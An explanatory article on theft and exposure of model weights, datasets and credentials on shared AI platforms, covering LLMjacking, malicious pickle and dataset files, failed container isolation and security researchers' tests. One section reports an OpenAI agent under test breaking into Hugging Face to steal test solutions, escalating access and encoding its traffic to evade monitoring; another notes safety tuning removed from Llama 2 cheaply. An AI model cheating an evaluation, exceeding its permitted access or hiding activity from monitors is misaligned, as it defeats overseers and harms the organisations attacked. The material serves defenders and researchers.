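# Theft and exposure of model weights and training data in shared AI platforms

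## What a shared AI platform stores and what its customers share

A shared AI platform is an online service where many customers store, train or run artificial intelligence models on the same infrastructure. Customers don't have to buy graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, or employ people to maintain them. But they give the platform things they would otherwise keep in-house, such as training data, the questions their users type, passwords to other systems and often the model itself. A model consists of a design and its weights, the numbers set during training. Many designs are public, so anyone who obtains the weights can usually run the model.

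Some platforms, such as OpenAI's, mainly sell access to their owner's models. Others host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and let customers adapt them. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, is one of these. In October 2026, intruders reached secrets, billing records and datasets there, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The company's public documentation is detailed enough to trace a job through the whole system.

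### One customer's job

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that drafts replies to claims letters, and has several thousand old letters with the replies its staff wrote. It opens an account and creates an API key, a string of characters that its programs attach to every request to prove who is calling. This key is the job's first secret, meaning a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. The key is important because Fireworks AI ties every model, training job and deployment to an account.

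The insurer then uploads its letters. In Fireworks AI's procedure for programmers, the insurer's program first creates a dataset record, which is little more than a name, and then sends the file. A file under 150 MB can go straight to the platform. For a larger one, the platform issues a signed link, a web address in Google's cloud storage with upload permission built in. Either way, the letters end up in storage that the platform manages. According to Fireworks AI's *Secure Training*, the platform's own database keeps only a reference to them. The letters stay until the customer deletes them, which it may do as soon as the job has finished. OpenAI likewise keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, unless the customer has set an expiry date, so a dataset can easily remain in storage after its project has ended.

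The insurer then chooses a base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called the adapter. Fine-tuning can require another secret. For example, users of the chipmaker AMD's fine-tuning software must supply a token for Hugging Face, a large public library of models, and the software stores that token for the project.

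Fireworks used to run the whole training procedure on the uploaded file, but it no longer accepts new jobs of that kind. Customers now write the procedure themselves, run it on their own computers and send the data to the platform's GPUs in small batches of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of words. *Tinker*, the training service from the start-up Thinking Machines, divides the work in much the same way. With this method Fireworks stores no dataset file, but the letters still pass through its machines. Fireworks acknowledges that "those tokens are your data," and anyone with the base model's public vocabulary can turn them back into text.

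During training, the customer's program or the platform saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that an interrupted job can resume. A checkpoint from an unfinished run is often a working model, though a weaker one. Fireworks AI keeps checkpoints and job logs for 30 days, or less if the customer asks it to delete them sooner. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* states that Tinker keeps a checkpoint until the customer deletes it, unless the customer has set a lifetime for it. Tinker offers checkpoints with the weights alone and larger ones that also include the training algorithm's internal state.

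An adapter works only with its base model, so to deploy it, the platform loads the base model into GPU memory and applies the adapter on top. Fireworks does this only on GPUs reserved for one account, where a single copy of the base model can support several adapters and each request specifies which one to use. Once deployed, the insurer's adapter exists both as a file in storage and as numbers in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how to protect weights in GPU memory, contrasts serving a model with training it. Weights change constantly during training and tend to be kept in a few tightly managed clusters. To serve a model, the operator loads a fixed copy at start-up and leaves it in memory for as long as the service runs, often on many rented machines at once.

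When claims letters start to arrive, the platform begins to handle inference data, which consists of the prompts and files that go into the model and the answers that come out. By default, Fireworks AI holds this data only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The industry calls this policy zero data retention. Fireworks does log metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request, and some of its functions store more. Batch jobs, which process a large file of requests in one go, need a stored dataset, and the Responses API stores whole conversations for up to 30 days unless the developer switches this off. OpenAI by default keeps logs for detecting abuse, which can contain prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days. A developer who lets Google's model draw on Google Maps accepts 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs, and Google Cloud states in *Gemini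 Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* that this storage cannot be disabled. To work out how long its letters are stored, the insurer therefore needs to know which functions its programmers called as well as which platform they used.

The records become more detailed if the insurer moves from drafting letters to using an agent, a program in which the model itself opens files, runs commands and calls other software. An agent trace is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and it can include secrets that nobody meant to send. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI, was uploading far more of its customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete everything, but the code had already been on its servers, and Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out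 that developers whose code contained cloud credentials or database passwords might have to replace them anyway.

Finally the insurer tests the model, usually with an evaluator, a small program that scores the answers. An evaluator often needs a key to reach something outside the platform, such as another company's model that acts as a grader, and the customer can store such keys on the platform. Fireworks AI's *Using Secrets* explains that the platform passes every stored secret to the evaluator as an environment variable, a named value that the evaluator's code can read, whether or not the test needs it. Prime Intellect's *Secrets* describes a narrower option on another platform, where a customer can tie a secret to a single environment or create it once and link it to several. A thief who steals a grader key can use the insurer's account at the other AI company, and the insurer pays for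 that use.

### Which layers the customers share

The insurer's job runs on two sets of systems: the control plane, which manages work, and the data plane, which carries it out. The control plane keeps the accounts, keys, bills and list of jobs, and it issues the signed links. The data plane consists of the GPU machines that train and serve models and the storage they read from. Large files don't pass through the control plane, but it controls who may fetch them. A program with the insurer's API key can list the account's models, request download links and copy the weights without using a GPU. In Fireworks AI's commands for doing this, the final download doesn't include a key because the link itself grants access.

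All customers depend on the same control plane. Each has its own account, but the accounts are separated by software that checks, at every request, whose key is being used. Storage works in a similar way, though customers who want more isolation have two options. They can keep the dataset in their own cloud storage and let Fireworks read it there, or leave it with Fireworks and hold the encryption key themselves.

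All customers also share the job scheduler, the software that decides which machine does which work. In mid-2025, Fireworks AI's scheduler covered eight cloud providers and 18 regions, according to *Build for Scale with Fireworks Virtual Cloud (GA)*. Customers can limit where their work runs, for example to satisfy a regulator.

Whether customers share GPUs depends on what they buy. In the cheaper option, which Fireworks AI's *Serverless Overview* describes as "multi-tenant", many customers send requests to the same hosted models and pay by the token. The more expensive option reserves GPUs for one account, and the insurer needs it because its adapter will not run on the shared service. Training can also be shared. Fireworks AI runs a common pool for adapter jobs, and *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article on the launch of Tinker, says LoRA lets several customers' training runs use one pool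 on Tinker. The runs all use the same base model and differ only in their small adapters.

A prompt cache stores the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, so that the next request with the same opening starts faster. Fireworks AI keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared service. On reserved GPUs, which serve a single customer, all requests use one cache by default. This is a concern when that customer has customers of its own, but the developer can separate their caches by adding a label to each request. Cached material can remain after the request ends, for up to several hours at Fireworks and up to 24 hours at OpenAI.

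A platform that rents its GPUs from a cloud company controls its own software on them, but the cloud company owns the buildings, servers, cables and switches. Jain and colleagues note that several tenants' traffic may cross the same switches. The insurer has a contract with Fireworks but may never have heard of the cloud company whose hardware holds its adapter.

Isolation is the technical separation between customers. Fireworks AI states that reserved workloads run in "logically isolated environments" on private networks, and that it encrypts data in transit and in storage. "Logically" means that software separates customers who may share the same equipment. How well they are separated depends on that software, which customers can rarely inspect.

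### How large the files are

The size of a model follows from one multiplication, parameters times bytes per parameter, where a parameter is a single weight. A model with 70 billion parameters, at the common precision of 2 bytes each, takes

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

Operators often round the weights to a coarser precision to save memory. At 1 byte each, the same model takes 70 GB, and at half a byte, about 35 GB. A full training checkpoint is larger than the weights alone because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. If these take 4 bytes each, they add 560 GB to the 140 GB of weights in a full fine-tuning run.

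Adapters are far smaller, for a reason that lies in how LoRA works. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. To change a matrix with d rows and k columns directly, training would have to adjust all d × k entries. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices, one of d by r and one of r by k, whose product has the same shape as the original, and the model adds this product to the original matrix. The number r, the rank, is small, and the customer chooses it. The adapter therefore needs

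r × d + r × k = r(d + k)

parameters for each matrix it modifies. With rank 16 and a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, that makes 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 parameters, against 67,108,864 in the original, or about 0.4%. If all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model sat in matrices of that shape, an adapter for the whole of it would take roughly 0.55 GB, less than many films.

The insurer's base model is public, so a thief needs to steal only the half-gigabyte adapter, not the 140 GB base model. Adding the adapter to a free download of the base model reproduces everything the insurer paid to train.

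### Theft, exposure and imitation

Weight theft is the copying of a model, an adapter or a checkpoint out of the system without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. The thief can then run the model elsewhere, where the owner cannot switch it off or see what it does.

Data theft covers everything else in the insurer's account: the letters, stored prompts and answers, agent traces, bills and secrets. The consequences depend on the item, since the insurer can cancel a stolen key within minutes but cannot recall a claimant's medical history.

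Data is exposed when people who should not have access to it can reach it, whether or not anyone does. For example, Tinker has a command that lets the owner of a training run publish a checkpoint so that other users can load it. An employee who runs this command on the wrong checkpoint exposes the company's weights without any attack, and the company may never find out whether anyone copied them.

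Someone with an ordinary account can imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation or model extraction. The new model approximates the original, whose weights never leave the platform. Imitation falls outside the subject of theft and exposure because it requires no break-in or lapse in storage. It also calls for different defences, such as watching for unusual patterns of questions.

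## Why attackers want model weights, data and access

A thief can immediately sell a working key to an AI account. A copy of a model's weights may be worth far more, but only to someone who has the hardware to run the model or can extort its owner by threatening to release the weights. Shared platforms therefore attract several kinds of attackers, including resellers, extortionists and intelligence services.

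### Closed weights

The owner of a closed model sells its answers and keeps the weights private. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI threats, explains that someone who steals the weights can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost, because the weights are the product of all the computing, data collection and algorithmic work that went into training.

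A rival company could save money by stealing a model's weights, but it could hardly admit where its product came from. It could also distill the model instead. SecurityBrief US reports that Google regularly sees coordinated distillation campaigns against its models, some with more than 100 million prompts. A distilled model only approximates the original, so theft would still give a rival more than distillation, though probably at greater legal risk.

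A state has less to fear from the courts. With the weights, its military or intelligence service could run a foreign model on its own machines, beyond the developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society on what AI security needs most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. The ranking reflects these people's concerns, not a count of attacks. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and, as they disclose, could profit if others adopt the recommendations.

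Criminals also want weights to escape the owner's controls. When a model runs on its owner's servers, the owner can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites researchers who spent about $200 renting a single GPU and completely bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used LoRA, the same method that produces the insurer's adapter. Llama 2 is old, but the method needs only a model's weights and some training examples.

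These researchers did not need to steal Llama 2, because anyone could download it. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can do the same with a newer open model, so stealing a closed one is worthwhile only if it is noticeably better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average. If open models catch up, criminals will have less reason to steal closed weights.

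### Fine-tuned models and training data

The insurer's adapter only drafts replies to claims letters in the company's style. Another insurer might find it useful, but the company that owns it is the most likely to pay for it. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat analysts saw several groups steal AI models, prompts, source code and research, and threaten to publish them unless the victims paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* lists victims in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, in North America and Europe. An extortionist doesn't need GPUs or knowledge of AI, and the stolen model doesn't have to work well, as long as its owner badly wants to keep it private.

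Spies want specialised models because a fine-tuned model, together with its training data, can show what a laboratory is working on and how far it has got. Infosecurity Magazine also describes a group that Google tracks as UNC6508 and links to the Chinese state, which targets unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

Training data can be worth more than the model made from it. The insurer's adapter works only with one base model and loses value when a better base appears. The letters and the staff's replies can train an adapter for any model, including future ones, so a competitor who obtained them could repeat the whole project. The letters also contain names, injuries and perhaps bank details, which are useful for fraud whether or not anyone trains on them. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts Uber's report that an attacker used Fireworks'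 credentials to read driver's licence data.

### Prompts and agent traces

People paste many kinds of information into AI chats, including passwords that an attacker could use. The workspace software company Notion used Fireworks for a feature that showed customers how they were using AI, and Fireworks reported that the affected data included chat transcripts. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the transcripts from the vast majority of affected workspaces had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. This makes it harder to blackmail or impersonate the writers, but an attacker can use a password in the text just as easily without knowing who wrote it. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI during the period.

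Agent traces are even more likely to contain credentials. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had given Fireworks a key to a store of such traces. David reports that unredacted credentials in those traces led to a tampered extension in the marketplace cache from which Cursor distributes extensions. The attacker could use the traces to reach other software, regardless of the value of the code in them.

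### Secrets and computing time

The value of a secret, such as a key or password, depends on what it gives access to. Many companies send their AI requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request on to one of several model providers and so holds the keys to all of them. In an attack that Microsoft (2026) analysed, intruders collected these provider keys from a gateway, along with its master key and database logins. Attackers also store and sort secrets in bulk. Google's analysts found a server with a tool for checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services.

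Shared platforms hold many such keys. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, reports that the first Fireworks break-in reached secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials there in July 2026.

A key to an AI account also gives the thief computing time, which has a market price, so the thief can make money without taking any of the victim's files. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in May 2026, or about 1,600 a second.

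Spies also steal computing time to keep their use of AI secret. Techzine reports that UNC6508 ran open-weight models on its victims' infrastructure, where no AI company could monitor the prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* warns that an extra job may go unnoticed at universities and medical research centres because their legitimate projects already use a lot of computing.

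### How LLMjacking works

LLMjacking means stealing access to AI models to use or resell it while the victim pays. The name comes from large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. The most detailed recent account is *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for other companies. It draws on incidents Mandiant handled in 2026 at several cloud and AI providers.

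The attack usually starts with a credential. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) lists the most common types, including keys to the cloud accounts that programs use, access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub, and session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. Some victims had left keys in public code. A group Google calls UNC6993 got into one cloud system through a badly configured account key. It also ran a fake portal that persuaded people to hand over session tokens from a genuine AI service. These tokens let the group in without a password or the second login step that many companies require.

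The first credential attackers get often doesn't give them access to an AI service, so they look for others. They search code, databases and access logs for passwords and keys, and use the permissions they already have to gain broader ones. Some reach the secret manager, the central system where a company stores its credentials.

Attackers then switch on AI models in the victim's cloud account. Sugue (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents the victim had never activated the AI services that appeared on its bill. A company that uses no AI can therefore become a victim if an attacker can turn these services on in its cloud account. One attacker kept creating accounts and deleting them shortly afterwards to avoid the victim's controls, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

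Finally, the attackers use the access or sell it. Google's analysts call the resale services "LLM Mixers". A mixer pools stolen keys behind a single gateway. A customer sends a prompt to the gateway, which forwards it to the AI provider with one of the stolen keys and passes the answer back. The provider sees a request from a legitimate account and charges that account's owner.

In one incident, such a service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim's bill grew by almost $1 million. The service would have needed about 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much, but it could profit with far fewer customers because it paid nothing for the models. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that resellers can't profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many use stolen credentials.

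Different groups increasingly handle the break-in and the resale. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's analysts have begun to notice a "division of labor" between groups that obtain access and groups that run the mixers. For example, UNC6780, another group that Google tracks, spreads malicious code through public software libraries, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Thieves can therefore profit without finding customers for AI access themselves, and resellers don't need to know how to break in. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, which suggests strong demand.

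In some of Mandiant's cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In one case the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. These individual incidents don't show what a typical victim loses, but they show that large charges can build up well before a monthly invoice reveals them. Costs build up more gradually in cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

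Unit 42 warns that rival states can use these resellers to reach the most advanced models and train their own on the answers, at a fraction of the usual cost. The resellers may also collect training material. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* describes unauthorised services that log every prompt and answer, and traces this material to fraud and distillation. It also found that the services secretly substitute a cheaper model in nearly half of all calls. The services it studied also get access through fraudulent or pooled accounts. SOCRadar sells monitoring of criminal markets, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous.

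Greig reported that Fireworks described its October break-ins as part of the LLMjacking wave. If the intruders mainly wanted access they could resell, they may have taken datasets and weights only because they could get to them.

### Known thefts and leaks of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. But in at least three earlier incidents, unreleased or restricted weights entered circulation, and one of these incidents looks very much like theft.

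In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and its private image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. This was theft in the ordinary sense, and it contradicts the expert report's statement unless that statement covers only the large general-purpose models that are the report's main subject. NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, a public image model, so the private part was the additional training, much as it is for the insurer.

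In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, leaked without any known break-in. Meta was giving them to researchers who applied, and about a week after it announced the model, a download link appeared on the public forum 4chan. Apparently someone who was allowed to have the weights shared them without permission.

In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer that had early access to the model. Because the weights leaked through a customer, stronger defences on Mistral's own servers would not have stopped the leak.

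More cases have been documented since December 2025. Google reported extortion cases involving stolen models in September 2026, but the published accounts identify the victims only by industry. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what kind of models were stolen or how much they were worth.

Fireworks, by contrast, is a named company that has confirmed its incident. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the early October break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The Chinese summary refers to unfinished model weights, which most naturally means checkpoints from unfinished training runs. A thief could often use these. If "incomplete" instead means that the intruders reached only parts of the files, they may have nothing they can run. Fireworks' wording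 also doesn't make clear whether anyone copied the weights or only had access to them. The case is therefore an acknowledged breach of customers' private weights on a shared platform, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a leading closed model.

The lack of confirmed cases does not show that nobody has stolen a model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an owner without good logs may never notice. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to say little, and a state that stole a model would be unlikely to publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

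### The open-weights objection

One can object that weight theft is a side issue on shared platforms, because most of the models there are free to download. Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models. Releasebot's *Fireworks AI Release Notes* shows that Fireworks' customers also train open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in a shared pool or as adapters on reserved machines. Even some very large models are available, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the full weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The asterisk refers to a licence that limits what users may lawfully do with the model, but a thief who ignores licences has no reason to break in for weights that anyone can download.

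The objection is right about base models, and most of the known losses at Fireworks are consistent with it. The intruders reached secrets, billing records, datasets and transcripts, all of which belonged to customers and were not publicly available. An adapter consists of weights, but it also belongs to the customer and is not publicly available.

The objection is weaker when a customer retrains a whole open model instead of adding an adapter, because the result is a full-sized private model. Its value to a thief depends on how much the retraining changed it. A slight change in tone is hardly worth stealing, but a model that has learned from years of confidential research might be.

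Attackers have reason to steal weights they can't download, such as the closed weights on OpenAI's platform. A developer may also rent machines from a cloud company to train or serve a model it never intends to publish. Even a model meant for open release is secret until then. Someone who steals a checkpoint during training gets the model months before everyone else, and possibly before the developer has added safeguards.

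Free weights don't make access worthless either. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB,

which is more than any single GPU can hold. Anyone may download the file, but running it takes a group of expensive machines, so a key to a platform that already runs the model is still worth stealing. UNC6508 had free models to work with, and it broke into other people's systems to run them.

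## Break-ins through customer files and failed isolation

An attacker can get a program onto a shared AI platform without a stolen key, because anyone can open an account and upload a file for the platform to run. A photo site only has to store and display the pictures it receives, but an AI platform has to load and run a model, or open a dataset and convert it into another form. Replicate hosts customers' models, and its staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that a big part of its business is taking code from users and running it on live systems.

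### Files that carry instructions

Many model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can store almost any object from a program. When someone opens the file, Python rebuilds the object by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can start other programs. Python's documentation warns users about this, as Wiz, a cloud security company, points out in an account of its tests on Hugging Face. A newer format, Safetensors, avoids the problem because it holds only the model's weights, which are numbers, and a description of their layout.

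Hugging Face scans the pickle files that people upload and marks those that look dangerous, which warns anyone who might download them. When Wiz tested the platform in 2024, though, Hugging Face still let customers run marked models on its own machines because many people depended on the format, so the scan didn't protect the platform.

Other uploads are explicitly programs. Replicate's customers deliver each model in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The host machine keeps each container apart from other programs. The insurer's evaluator is also customer code that runs on the platform's machines.

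A dataset can also be used to break in, even if its data is only text, like the insurer's letters. Datasets often come with a configuration file that specifies where the data is and how the platform's loading software should read it. If the software doesn't check these settings well enough, whoever wrote them can make it open the wrong files or run code.

Wiz's researchers therefore expect AI services to have more trouble keeping customers apart. In a passage that SC Media quotes, they describe running users' models as "equivalent to executing arbitrary code". Ordinary cloud companies have run strangers' programs for about twenty years and have mostly kept them apart, but those companies assumed from the start that a customer's program might be hostile. Many AI platforms are younger and grew very fast, and their developers can easily treat a model as data when it is partly a program.

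### From one file to other systems

Most of these break-ins follow a similar pattern. A customer uploads a file, and the platform queues a job to process it. A worker, the machine or container that handles the job, opens the file and runs instructions hidden in it. These instructions run with the worker's permissions, and Elastic, a security software maker, warns that they may therefore look like the activity of a legitimate service.

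The worker needs secrets to do its job. These may include a password for the database where it records results and a token for the storage from which it fetches files, and the intruder can read both. Rented cloud machines often also have a metadata service, an internal address where a machine gets the credentials that prove its identity to the cloud company. If a container can reach that address, a program inside the container can get the whole machine's credentials.

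The intruder then uses these credentials to log in to other systems, which may hold further secrets. The intruder may not need a second software flaw, because the other systems accept the credentials as genuine.

Running customers' code is often a platform's product, so the platform can hardly guarantee that no customer's file will run harmful code. It has more control over what the workers that process those files can reach. If a hundred workers share one password with broad access, a single malicious file can endanger every customer. An intruder gains little from a worker whose token opens only the file it is processing and expires within minutes.

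### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An agent running on a set of OpenAI models under test followed this course when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that the company published on 27 July, eleven days after its first disclosure.

Hugging Face's engineers recovered logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier (2026) reprints the company's corrected summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. In that summary, Hugging Face says it believes the agent was trying to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions, which the agent thought Hugging Face might host.

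After two days of preparation, the agent reached Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday, 11 July, through the software that processes datasets. It first supplied a dataset whose configuration directed the loader to files on the worker's own disk. The loader checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones, and according to Elastic this check had already stopped the agent's attempts to reach the metadata service from outside. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT firm noze, explains that the check didn't cover local files. The worker returned its own secrets and source code as if they were data. Later the agent put code into a part of the configuration that the loader treated as a template (text with blanks for the software to fill in), and the worker ran the code.

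From the worker, the agent took over the machine it ran on and spread to eleven machines in all. Its access grew most late that evening, when a stolen credential shared by several systems gave it administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. The credential's account had these rights only because of a configuration error. The agent also found a signing key it could use to issue itself valid login tokens, and a key to the company's private network. noze concludes that misplaced keys and excessive permissions turned a limited compromise into a serious one.

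Dubach stresses in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion reached further than the small loss of customer data suggests. The agent read an internal database, a few source-code repositories and a single stored record containing 136 keys. It also obtained permission to change code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 of the agent's operations on the stores that hold credentials and cluster keys.

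Hugging Face says the only customer content the agent opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. The agent also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and it checked published software packages and found them clean. On the machines it examined, the company found no changes to the database and no bulk copying from it.

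The agent's aim may have limited the loss as much as the company's defences did. It was looking for test solutions, whereas a thief with the same administrator rights would probably have looked for private models. The agent also seems to have avoided damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

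Nearly all of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, which has publicly corrected its account. The company first described the contents of the five datasets as test solutions but now mentions only an apparent connection. Dubach looked for results from the planned outside assessment and found none by 16 August. He also warns against concluding too much from the clean software packages, since the agent had permission to change code even if no change reached the public.

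Several monitoring systems raised alerts, but Hugging Face did not cut off the agent's access until Monday, 13 July. noze attributes the delay to nobody having ranked the alerts as serious or connected them with each other. The agent had also made its traffic hard to recognise by encoding its commands and stolen material and sending them through ordinary public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets involved, and the engineers found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that searches its logs only for readable keys could therefore badly underestimate a theft.

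Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but an automated attacker loses very little when an action fails. noze quotes the timeline's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

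### The open sandbox at Modal

The agent operated from Modal, a platform where customers run code on rented machines. Modal runs this code in sandboxes, which confine a program so that it can't affect others. One customer's application compiled and ran any code sent to it from the internet, without requiring a login. The agent was running commands there with administrator rights by 04:01 UTC on 9 July, about an hour and a half after its first recorded action.

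Modal says the agent's code stayed inside the customer's own container and affected no other customer. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the platform "was not compromised in any way". Hugging Face has since changed its wording to match Modal's account. It first described a sandbox on a provider's infrastructure, and now describes one that a user of the provider had set up. Dubach reports that this user's identity is unknown.

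Cloud providers are usually responsible for isolating customers from one another, while each customer is responsible for what its own programs expose. Under that division, the Modal customer is at fault. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, also traces the exposure to the customer's configuration. Modal says its sandboxes accept traffic without a login only if the customer sets them up that way.

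This division protects Modal's other customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face. Although the isolation apparently held, the sandbox served as a base for attacking Hugging Face for more than four days because programs inside it could send traffic to the internet. Modal recommends that customers restrict outgoing traffic to what they need. A platform could instead block all such traffic until the customer allows it, but many jobs have to download models or software libraries, so this default would make extra work for many harmless customers.

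Dubach assigns responsibility according to what each party controls. The owner of a test controls its goal, tools and starting environment. Infrastructure providers control isolation within their services, and the company under attack controls its own detection and response. Under this scheme, the open application was one of several failures. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, says the models got into four outside accounts on four public services, including the one at Modal.

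### What researchers found by testing isolation

Researchers had demonstrated similar break-ins two years earlier. In 2024, Wiz published tests of several AI platforms in which its staff started as ordinary customers and tried to reach other customers' data.

Wiz researchers copied GPT-2, a public model, added code to its pickle file and ran it on Hugging Face. The code ran in a container that could reach the cloud's metadata service. The researchers obtained the host machine's identity, read secrets in the cluster and showed that they could extend their access further. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

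A second test at Hugging Face used Spaces, its service for hosting apps. The platform confined running apps well but placed fewer limits on code that ran while apps were being built. It stored finished apps as ready-to-run containers in a registry shared by many customers. The researchers could read everything in the registry and could have overwritten other customers' apps.

Wiz advised platforms to block containers from the metadata service and to require a login for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and began using its products to search for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. But the agent in July 2026 also obtained a machine's credentials from the metadata service, though perhaps in a different part of Hugging Face's systems.

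Replicate's container isolated Wiz's code more effectively, preventing it from escaping to the host machine or sending commands to the cluster. But the container shared a network with another program, which Replicate trusted to pass jobs to the model. That program had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of many customers' requests, and the researchers inserted their own commands into that connection. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how they intercepted a request, captured its prompt and answer, and showed that they could alter the answer. The same access would have exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.

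On 2 February 2024, less than a day after talking to Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges that made this possible. It had encrypted the traffic by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Its staff admit they already knew the traffic needed encryption. They had postponed the work because they thought the isolation between containers gave them more time.

SAP, the German maker of business software, offers a service called AI Core for training and running models. Wiz's researchers found five flaws there that together gave them administrator rights over the service's cluster. SecurityWeek reports that they gained access to customers' credentials for Amazon's, Microsoft's and SAP's clouds, so an attacker could have moved on to systems that SAP didn't run. The researchers also say in TechRadar's *SAP's AI Core platform has some worrying security flaws, so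 patch now* that an attacker could have taken models, datasets and code from other customers' containers. SAP released patches for all five flaws on 15 May 2024, and Wiz's *SAPwned* reports no compromise of customer data.

Each of these platforms had made its own mistakes, but a flaw in software they all use can endanger many platforms at once. Many AI services install the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets containers use Nvidia's GPUs. To do this, the toolkit makes some of the host machine's files visible inside the container. Wiz found that a specially prepared container could make the host's entire file system visible. The toolkit checked that file locations were safe only before it started, and its own later steps could change where those locations led.

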